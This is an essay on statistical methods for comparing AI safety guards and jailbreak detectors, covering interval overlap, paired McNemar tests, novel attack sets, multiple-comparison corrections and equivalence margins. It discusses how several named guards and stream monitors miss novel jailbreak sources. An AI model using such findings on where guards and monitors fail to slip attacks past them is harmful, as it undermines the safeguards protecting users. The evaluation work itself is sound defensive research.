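*Gate AI* compares its detector with rivals' published scores, without rerunning the rivals. If a rival's score falls inside the detector's 95% interval, the paper calls the comparison "within noise" and doesn't claim a win.

Checking whether a rival's score falls inside Gate AI's interval is more careful than ranking point estimates, but it treats the rival's score as if it had no error. A score at the edge of the interval is 1.96 standard errors from Gate AI's. If the rival has the same standard error and its score is independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 times as large, so z is only 1.39 and p is about 0.17. If the rival's developers tested it on a quarter as many rows, its standard error would be twice Gate AI's and p would be about 0.38. A score just outside the interval is therefore weak evidence that either detector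 is better.

Gate AI's developers try to allow for smaller test sets. If a rival's published score comes from fewer rows, they repeatedly draw that many rows from their own results and use the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. On ilion-bench, where they have 400 rows and the rivals have 380, the interval for Gate AI's F1 of 0.845 runs from 0.837 to 0.855.

That interval is much too narrow. Its width is about what we would expect if each draw left out 20 of the 400 rows, so it measures how much the score depends on which 20 rows are left out rather than how much it would vary on a new test set. If each draw kept all 400 rows, the interval would have no width. If about half of the rows are harmful, an ordinary bootstrap would give roughly 0.81 to 0.88. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, has a published F1 of 0.809 on this benchmark, which is far outside the narrow interval but near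 the edge of the ordinary one.

### When the margin is less than one half-width

In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a similar limit for guards they ran themselves. MEMBRANE is a guard that consults stored notes on past attacks. They tested it and competing guards on HarmBench, with 320 harmful and 320 benign prompts for each type of attack, and on AgentHarm, with 176 of each. For every guard, they report 95% intervals for the share of harmful prompts it let through and the share of benign prompts it refused.

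The half-width of these intervals is greatest for rates near 50%, where it is 5.4 points on HarmBench and 7.3 on AgentHarm. Choi and colleagues advise treating two guards as indistinguishable on an attack if their rates differ by less than that.

For rates near 50%, a margin of one half-width gives p of about 0.17 if the guards' errors are independent, as in the Gate AI case, and exactly 0.05 if their correlation is 0.5. The one-half-width limit is therefore a reasonable substitute for a paired test when both rates are near 50% and the guards share many of their errors.

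The same limit is too strict for rates near 0% or 100%. MEMBRANE's narrowest win on HarmBench was against GuardReasoner, a fine-tuned guard, on the AutoDAN-Turbo attack. Their F1 scores were 87.4 and 86.5, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of benign prompts admitted. MEMBRANE let through 20.5% of the harmful prompts and GuardReasoner 19.1%, a difference far too small to rank them. But MEMBRANE refused 2.9% of the benign prompts, averaged over three runs, and GuardReasoner refused 7.2%.

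MEMBRANE and GuardReasoner differ by 4.3 points in false refusals. Neither rule detects this difference, because it is below the limit of 5.4 and the two intervals, 1.6% to 5.4% and 4.8% to 10.6%, overlap. The paired test would detect it. In a typical run, MEMBRANE refused 9 or 10 benign prompts and GuardReasoner refused 23, so McNemar's exact p would be at most 0.035 if they never refused the same prompt, and smaller if they shared any refusals.

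### The case for the strict rule, and against it

The main argument for the overlap rule is that it needs only published intervals. Schenker and Gentleman allow it for formal testing only if the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better method. A reader comparing guards in a published table often lacks that information. *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals* (Payton, Greenstone and Schenker, 2003) likewise makes recommendations for situations where no standard test exists, but several standard tests exist for comparing guards scored on the same rows.

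Another argument for the rule is that it leaves room for errors that the row-level intervals ignore. At a correlation of 0.5, non-overlap would still imply significance at the 5% level even if the true standard error of delta were twice the reported one. Doubling the standard error corresponds to a design effect of 4, which is enough for the related records in the CASCADE audit but not for the invented test set with 20 variants of each request.

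The extra strictness also helps with multiple comparisons. Young divides 0.05 by the 45 pairs of guards, which gives a threshold of about 0.0011. If the standard errors are equal and the correlation is at least 0.28, intervals that do not overlap guarantee a p-value below that threshold.

The size of this safety margin depends on the correlation between the guards' scores, which has little to do with how many paraphrases the test set contains or how many labels are wrong. For independent scores, the margin covers a true standard error up to 1.4 times the reported one. For two versions of the same guard with a correlation of 0.9, it covers one up to 4.5 times the reported one. The rule is therefore strictest for similar guards, where pairing would help most. A researcher who has both guards' outputs can resample groups, train more seeds or relabel the discordant rows to measure each source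 of error instead of relying on the margin to cover it.

Even a reader with only the published intervals can do better than checking for overlap. Dividing the full width of each 95% interval by 3.92 gives the two standard errors, and

z = delta / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

is the z-value for independent scores. If the real correlation is positive, the true z-value is larger, so this calculation is still cautious, but less so than the overlap rule. For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, it gives z = 1.8 and p of about 0.07. The intervals alone therefore don't establish Qwen3Guard's lead, but they come much closer to doing so than their overlap suggests.

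### Where the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that both scores are roughly normal and that the standard errors are accurate. Neither is true for a guard with a near-perfect score on a small test set. In the earlier example, four of the 100 rows were discordant, all in guard B's favor, and McNemar's exact p was 0.125. If B is right on all 100 rows, its bootstrap interval has no width and A's percentile interval runs from 92% to 99%, so the two don't overlap.

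The Wilson interval handles this case better. It gives overlapping intervals of 90.2% to 98.4% for A and 96.3% to 100% for B. A perfect AUPRC also gets a bootstrap interval of zero width, and that interval needs the same care.

A weaker guarantee holds for intervals of any shape. If two guards have the same true score and their intervals don't overlap, at least one interval must miss that score. So if each interval has 95% coverage, guards with the same true score will have non-overlapping intervals at most 10% of the time, however correlated their results are. On small test sets, bootstrap intervals often have less than 95% coverage.

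The guarantee also assumes that both guards' rows come from the same source. Each guard can have its own random sample from that source, in which case the correlation is zero and the guarantee still holds. It fails if the sources differ or if the hardest rows are missing for one guard, because the two scores then describe different tasks. For example, guard A has an F1 of 0.800 when 20% of rows are harmful, but would have about 0.24 when 1% are. With 1,000 rows in each test set, the same guard's two intervals would be far apart. Before using published intervals, a reader should at least check that the number of harmful rows, the number of benign rows and the benchmark version are the same in both papers.

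## When a difference on a novel set can be called decisive

Attackers change their methods once a guard blocks the old ones, so a deployed guard keeps receiving prompts unlike those in its training data. A novel set tests how well guards handle such prompts. It contains items of a kind, source or policy that was presumably absent from their training data.

Novel sets are usually small because someone has to write and label the prompts, and a published set stops being novel once developers train on it. So the result that matters most for deployment, the one on the novel set, often has the widest interval.

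### Familiar and unfamiliar sources

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a classifier gains from training on the same sources as the test set. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 malicious and benign prompts from 18 datasets. On held-out rows from the datasets used in training, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.997. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of malicious-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

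Part of the gap probably comes from classifiers recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. After Fomin merged two datasets for this test, there were 17, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A classifier that recognizes one of these single-label datasets by its formatting can label all its prompts correctly without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy. The gap also averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with both kinds of prompt, so single-label datasets don't fully explain it.

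The loss also varied across four language models, with ordinary cross-validation giving an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than the test with whole datasets held out. When losses differ this much, a one-point lead on familiar sources is a poor guide to which classifier will lead on new ones. Across six datasets, the loss in accuracy ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points, so how robust a classifier looks could depend on which new dataset is used to test it.

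Fomin knew exactly what the classifiers had been trained on. The developers of a released guard model may not publish its training data, and then outsiders can only assume that a test set is new to it.

### Nine guards on 145 new prompts

Of the 1,445 prompts in Young's evaluation, 1,300 come from public collections and he created the other 145 for the study. He gives separate scores on the new prompts for nine of the ten guards. The intervals below are Wilson intervals computed from those scores. The WildGuard interval is based on an assumed 135 usable rows, the number implied by its published percentages.

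| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | 95% interval, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 43.0 to 59.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 41.6 to 57.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 39.0 to 55.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 33.5 to 49.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 26.6 to 41.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 22.8 to 37.5 |
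| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 21.0 to 35.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 18.5 to 32.4 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 17.9 to 31.7 |

Qwen3Guard drops from first place to fifth. It falls 57.2 points, with an interval of roughly 49 to 65, so chance can't explain a fall that large.

The intervals separate for 15 of the 36 pairs. Llama Guard 3 1B separates from Qwen3Guard and the four guards below it. Both Granite Guardian models separate from the four lowest guards, and WildGuard separates from Llama Guard 3 8B and Nemotron.

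Whether a difference is decisive under the overlap rule can depend on which interval formula is used. Granite Guardian 3.2 and Qwen3Guard differ by 23 prompts, or 15.9 points. Their Wilson intervals overlap by 0.2 points, so the difference is decisive only with the standard intervals, which are 0.02 points apart.

### A fall in accuracy without a fall in recall

Accuracy on the two sets isn't comparable, because the mix of harmful and benign prompts differs. The public set has 800 harmful and 500 benign prompts, and the new set has 135 and 10. (Young's table of sources lists another 100 benign prompts, but his totals and his error analysis agree with these numbers.)

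Suppose a guard catches 20% of harmful prompts and passes 98% of benign ones on both sets. On the public set it is right on 160 + 490 = 650 of 1,300 prompts, or 50%. On the new set it is right on about 27 + 10 = 37 of 145, or 25%, so its accuracy halves although its behavior hasn't changed.

Young doesn't split the scores on new prompts by class, but his other figures give a range for each guard's recall on both sets. He reports each guard's accuracy on all harmful prompts, and the ten new benign prompts can add at most ten correct answers. If WildGuard's ten missing rows are the new benign prompts, its recall can be calculated exactly.

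| Guard | Change in accuracy (points) | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | −57.2 | 90 to 91% | 29 to 36% |
| WildGuard 7B | −45.6 | 84% | 41% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | −40.6 | 48 to 49% | 19 to 26% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | −38.6 | 48 to 49% | 22 to 30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | −37.9 | 82 to 83% | 43 to 50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | −27.8 | 32 to 34% | 24 to 32% |
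| Llama Guard 3 8B | −26.2 | 21 to 22% | 19 to 27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | −9.9 | 58 to 59% | 47 to 55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | −6.5 | 49 to 51% | 46 to 53% |

Llama Guard 3 8B behaves almost exactly like the invented guard. Its accuracy falls by 26 points, but its recall may be no lower on new attacks than on public ones. Young concludes that all the models do substantially worse on new prompts. The recall figures clearly support this for the first five guards in the table, including Qwen3Guard, whose recall fell by at least 53 points. For the other four, most or all of the fall in accuracy could come from the class mix.

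The class mix also affects the ranking on the new prompts. Flagging everything would score 93% (135/145), far above any of the nine guards. Llama Guard 3 1B leads with 51.0% and probably catches more of the new attacks. That doesn't make it the better guard, because it also wrongly flags 36% of all benign prompts in the study, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard.

Ten benign prompts are too few to measure false alarms on new material. Even if a guard passed all ten, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. A novel set needs new benign prompts as well as new attacks, preferably in a similar style. A comparison should report each class separately.

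### What 145 rows can resolve

Near 50% accuracy, a 95% interval from 145 rows extends about 8 points on either side. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the guards differ by about 16 points, or 24 prompts.

McNemar's test can detect a smaller difference because it uses the pairing. Suppose exactly one of the two guards is right on 29 of the 145 rows, or a fifth of them. A split of 21 to 8 gives an exact p of 0.024, and a split of 20 to 9 gives 0.061, so the difference must be at least 13 rows, or 9 points, to be significant at the 0.05 level. With the mid-p version, a split of 20 to 9 is also significant, with a p of 0.043 and a difference of 7.6 points.

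These are the smallest observed differences that count as significant. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 10 points. If the guards still disagreed on a fifth of the rows, detecting a 5-point difference with the same 80% chance would take about 630 rows, and a 2-point difference would take about 3,900.

The new prompts may also carry less information than 145 independent ones. Of these, 75 come from just two categories of attack, and prompts that follow the same pattern tend to fool the same guards. A design effect of 2 would raise the detectable difference from 10 points to about 15. Young notes that he wrote the prompts in styles he expected to succeed, which limits how far the results apply to other new attacks.

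He reports McNemar's test only for the full set of 1,445 prompts. Publishing the discordant counts for the new prompts would let readers test the 21 pairs whose intervals overlap.

### Ten held-out sources

If a claim is about new sources of attack, the number of sources matters more than the number of rows. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore resamples whole sources. Its monitors watch a stream of prompts and raise an alarm when no known attack method explains the recent ones. After an alarm, every prompt goes to stricter review. One monitor, Persist-3, bases each decision on the latest 12 prompts, while another, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

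In one experiment, Persist-3 detected 46.7% of the switches to an unseen source. Resampling sources gives an interval of 35.2% to 62.3%. Treating the 1,835 test streams as independent would give about 44.4% to 49.0%, an interval one-sixth as wide.

Qian and colleagues also added each monitor to two existing defences, MTK and Prompt Guard 2. They replayed streams containing 1,729 attacks that had succeeded against the undefended model and measured how many more the combination would intercept. They computed the 95% intervals by resampling ten held-out sources, keeping all five random seeds for each source together.

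| Existing defence | Gain from Persist-3 (points) | Gain from SR-DKW (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | +7.4 (3.3 to 11.8) | +10.0 (4.1 to 16.1) |
| Prompt Guard 2 | +7.0 (2.6 to 12.6) | +9.6 (2.8 to 18.8) |

SR-DKW's gain is 2.6 points larger with both defences, but the monitors' intervals overlap. Qian and colleagues computed no interval for the difference, and they write in their appendix that the separate intervals "do not establish a difference between the monitors". They are right, because overlapping intervals show neither a difference nor a tie. They are less careful in the main text, where they write that SR-DKW blocks more attacks. That is true of these streams but may not hold for other sources.

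A paired interval would have been easy to compute from the existing results. For each held-out source, one subtracts Persist-3's gain from SR-DKW's and averages over the seeds, then resamples the ten averaged differences.

With MTK, the published intervals imply standard errors of about 2.2 and 3.1 points for the two gains. If the gains were independent, the interval for their difference would run from about −4.8 to +10.0 points. It would exclude zero only if the correlation between the gains were above about 0.93. That is possible, since both monitors use the same underlying evidence, but the paper doesn't report the correlation.

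A simpler check is to count the sources on which SR-DKW has the larger gain. SR-DKW would need at least nine of the ten for an exact p below 0.05, since eight would give 0.11.

Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the monitors didn't escalate the same number of prompts. With MTK, SR-DKW sent an extra 10.9% of prompts to review and Persist-3 an extra 8.0%, and a monitor that escalates more prompts will usually stop more attacks. The intervals for the gains over MTK or Prompt Guard 2 alone have a different limitation. As Qian and colleagues explain, adding a monitor can never reduce the number of attacks blocked, so a positive gain doesn't show that these monitors are better than any other trigger for extra review.

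### Many pairs and a selected winner

If all ten of Young's guards were equally accurate, at least one of the 45 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level about 63% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores with equal correlations.

Young divides 0.05 by the number of pairs, which is the Bonferroni correction. For 45 pairs, the corresponding intervals extend 3.26 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. With 145 rows and 29 discordant ones, the split would have to be at least 24 to 5, a difference of 13 points, to meet this stricter threshold.

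Llama Guard 3 1B leads Qwen3Guard by 25 rows on the new prompts. That lead would pass the Bonferroni threshold only if at most 58 rows were discordant. If the two guards' errors were uncorrelated, about 73 rows would be discordant, so the lead passes only if the errors have a correlation of at least 0.22. The guards' separate intervals don't overlap, but that alone doesn't establish significance after correction.

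Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, it multiplies the smallest by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, and it stops at the first result above 0.05. For p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.030, this gives 0.030, 0.040 and 0.030, so all three differences are significant. Bonferroni multiplies each by 3, so only the first is significant. Bonferroni is more convenient for intervals, because every interval uses the same adjusted confidence level.

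A researcher can reduce the correction by naming fewer comparisons in advance. Comparing one new guard with nine existing ones takes nine tests, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. But if the researcher picks the best of the ten guards after seeing the scores and compares it with the other nine, the correction should still cover all 45 pairs.

Picking the best guard also inflates its score. If ten equally good guards have an accuracy near 50% on 145 rows, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the highest score will be about 4.5 points too high on average. Comparing that guard with a fixed baseline will therefore overstate the difference in its favor.

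Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this bias for language model leaderboards. They repeatedly draw a sample of tasks smaller than the benchmark, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the average excess down to the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the top score was inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

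The correction was checked by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

A novel set is usually too small to split in half, but a researcher can use a public benchmark to choose which guards to compare on it. In Young's study, a researcher using the public prompts would choose Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, and would then make only one comparison on the new prompts. WildGuard caught 56 of the 135 new attacks. If Qwen3Guard passed nine of the ten benign prompts, in line with its overall rate, it caught 40. This difference of 16 would be significant under McNemar's exact test if the guards disagreed on no more than about 58 attacks. They would disagree on about 63 if their errors were unrelated, so even a slight positive correlation between their errors would make the difference significant.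 WildGuard therefore probably catches more of these new attacks, although Qwen3Guard leads on the public prompts.

### A rule fixed in advance

Correcting for 45 comparisons doesn't help if the researcher can also choose the metric, the baseline or the definition of success after seeing the results. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses a language model's activations to judge whether a case complies with a regulation. Before running any experiments, they decided that it would count as a success only if it beat the best of several simple baselines, such as word counts or text length, in at least 12 of 20 regulatory domains.

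A domain counted only if the paired bootstrap interval for the difference in ROC AUC lay above zero after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which makes it less strict than Bonferroni or Holm. For 12 of 20 domains to pass at the 5% level, the twelfth-smallest p-value must be below 0.05 × 12/20, or 0.03.

The final count was 11, so the detector missed the target. An earlier count of 13 would have met it, but Sadhu and colleagues found two computing errors. A filter on variable names had silently dropped a sentiment baseline, which was the strongest baseline in 14 of the 20 domains. One domain had also passed because of a rounding error. Its corrected p-value was 0.03 × 20/12, which is exactly 0.05 and fails the test, but the computer stored it as 0.0499….

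The fixed rule prevented Sadhu and colleagues from changing the target once they knew the count. Without it, they could have described the same results as a success, because the detector's AUC was higher than the best baseline's in 17 of the 20 domains and averaged 0.952 against 0.925. Missing the target doesn't show that the detector has no advantage, since three of the nine failures were in domains with 36 or fewer test pairs.

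The plan for comparing guards should name the test set, the metric, the thresholds, the treatment of unusable outputs, the resampling unit and the list of comparisons. It should also state the smallest difference that would matter.

### The practical margin

The practical margin is the smallest difference that would change which guard a team should deploy. It depends on the consequences of each kind of error, so the margin for recall can differ from the margin for false alarms. A team that pays people to review every flagged prompt may care about a one-point difference in the false-alarm rate, while another team might accept a false-alarm rate five points higher to catch more attacks.

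In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) accepts a winner if the interval for the difference excludes zero and the observed difference is at least 2 percentage points, a margin Huang uses when there is no better basis for choosing one. Among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, only 5 of the 45 pairs were "stable" under this rule. The result for one more pair changed when Huang reweighted the tasks, and the other 39 were "underpowered". With intervals adjusted for all 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

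The label "underpowered" can mean that the interval is too wide to show which system is better, or that the difference is reliably smaller than the margin. More data would help in the first case, but in the second it would only confirm that the choice hardly matters.

To show that two guards are practically equivalent, the whole interval for the difference must lie inside the margin, in this case between −2 and +2 points. A large p-value isn't enough. If two guards disagree on 2 of 100 rows and each is right on one of them, the difference is zero and p is 1, but the Bonett–Price interval runs from −3.8 to +3.8 points, so either guard could be better by more than the margin. If they disagreed on 200 of 10,000 rows, split 105 to 95, the interval would run from about −0.2 to +0.4 points. That result shows practical equivalence, even though its p-value is smaller, at about 0.5.

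A statistically significant difference can still lie inside the margin. The interval for LightGBM's lead over the support vector machine is 0.3 to 1.1 points, so with a 2-point margin the two classifiers are practically equivalent in accuracy on those prompts.

The usual equivalence test is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring a 90% interval to lie inside the margin. Using a 95% interval is somewhat stricter and lets the researcher use the same interval for every verdict.

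Showing that two models are equivalent often takes more data than people expect. In the running example, the standard error of the F1 delta is 0.023 on 1,000 rows. Even if the observed delta were zero, the test set would need about 5,000 similar rows for the 95% interval to fit inside a margin of 0.02.

### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines these requirements:

1. Before running the guards, fix the test set, metric, thresholds, margin, resampling unit and list of comparisons.
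2. Match the rows, report how many each guard lost in each class, and count the discordant rows separately for harmful and benign prompts. If the result is close, relabel the discordant rows.
3. Compute a paired interval for each delta, using whole requests, templates or sources as the resampling unit if the rows are related. With k comparisons, use a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/k.
4. If there are few discordant rows, also run McNemar's exact test, or the version that flips whole groups. If its corrected p-value is above 0.05, don't claim that either guard is better, even if the interval excludes zero.
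5. Compare the interval with zero and with the margin.

| Verdict | Where the interval for delta lies |
|---|---|
| Decisive | Entirely beyond the margin, in favor of one guard |
| Supported but not decisive | Entirely on one side of zero, but on both sides of the margin |
| Practically equivalent | Entirely inside the margin |
| Unresolved | On both sides of zero, and beyond the margin in at least one direction |

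This rule is stricter than Huang's, which compares only the observed difference with the margin. A difference of 2.1 points with an interval of 0.1 to 4.1 would pass Huang's test, although the true difference could easily be too small to matter. Under the stricter rule, the difference would be supported but not decisive.

A difference can be decisive even when the two guards' own intervals overlap, because the paired interval can still lie entirely beyond the margin. The guards' own intervals can also fail to overlap when the difference is too small to matter.

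Suppose an operator choosing between guards A and B sets a margin of 2 points and plans three comparisons. The first two use the benign and harmful rows of the running example. The third uses a novel set of 145 prompts, of which B alone gets 21 right and A alone gets 8 right. The table gives Bonett–Price intervals at the 98.3% confidence level, because there are three comparisons.

| Comparison | B minus A (points) | 98.3% interval | Verdict |
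|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on benign rows | +2.5 | +0.8 to +4.2 | Supported but not decisive |
| Correct on harmful rows | −5.0 | −12.6 to +2.7 | Unresolved |
| Correct on new prompts | +9.0 | −0.1 to +17.7 | Unresolved |

The data support the claim that B raises fewer false alarms, but the advantage could be too small to matter to the operator. If the 30 discordant benign rows were variants of only six requests, this comparison would be unresolved too.

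B's nine-point lead on the new prompts is the largest difference in the table, but it is unresolved. If this had been the only planned comparison, the 95% interval would have been +1.6 to +16.1, and the verdict would have been supported but not decisive. The operator can't drop the other two comparisons after seeing the results.

The operator can instead work out where more data would help. If the guards kept disagreeing at the same rates, about 450 harmful rows would be enough to show that A catches more attacks, and about 1,300 would make that difference decisive. B's advantage on benign rows would need about 8,500 rows to be decisive, because the observed difference is only half a point above the margin. Collecting more harmful prompts, especially from new sources, would therefore be more useful than collecting more benign ones.
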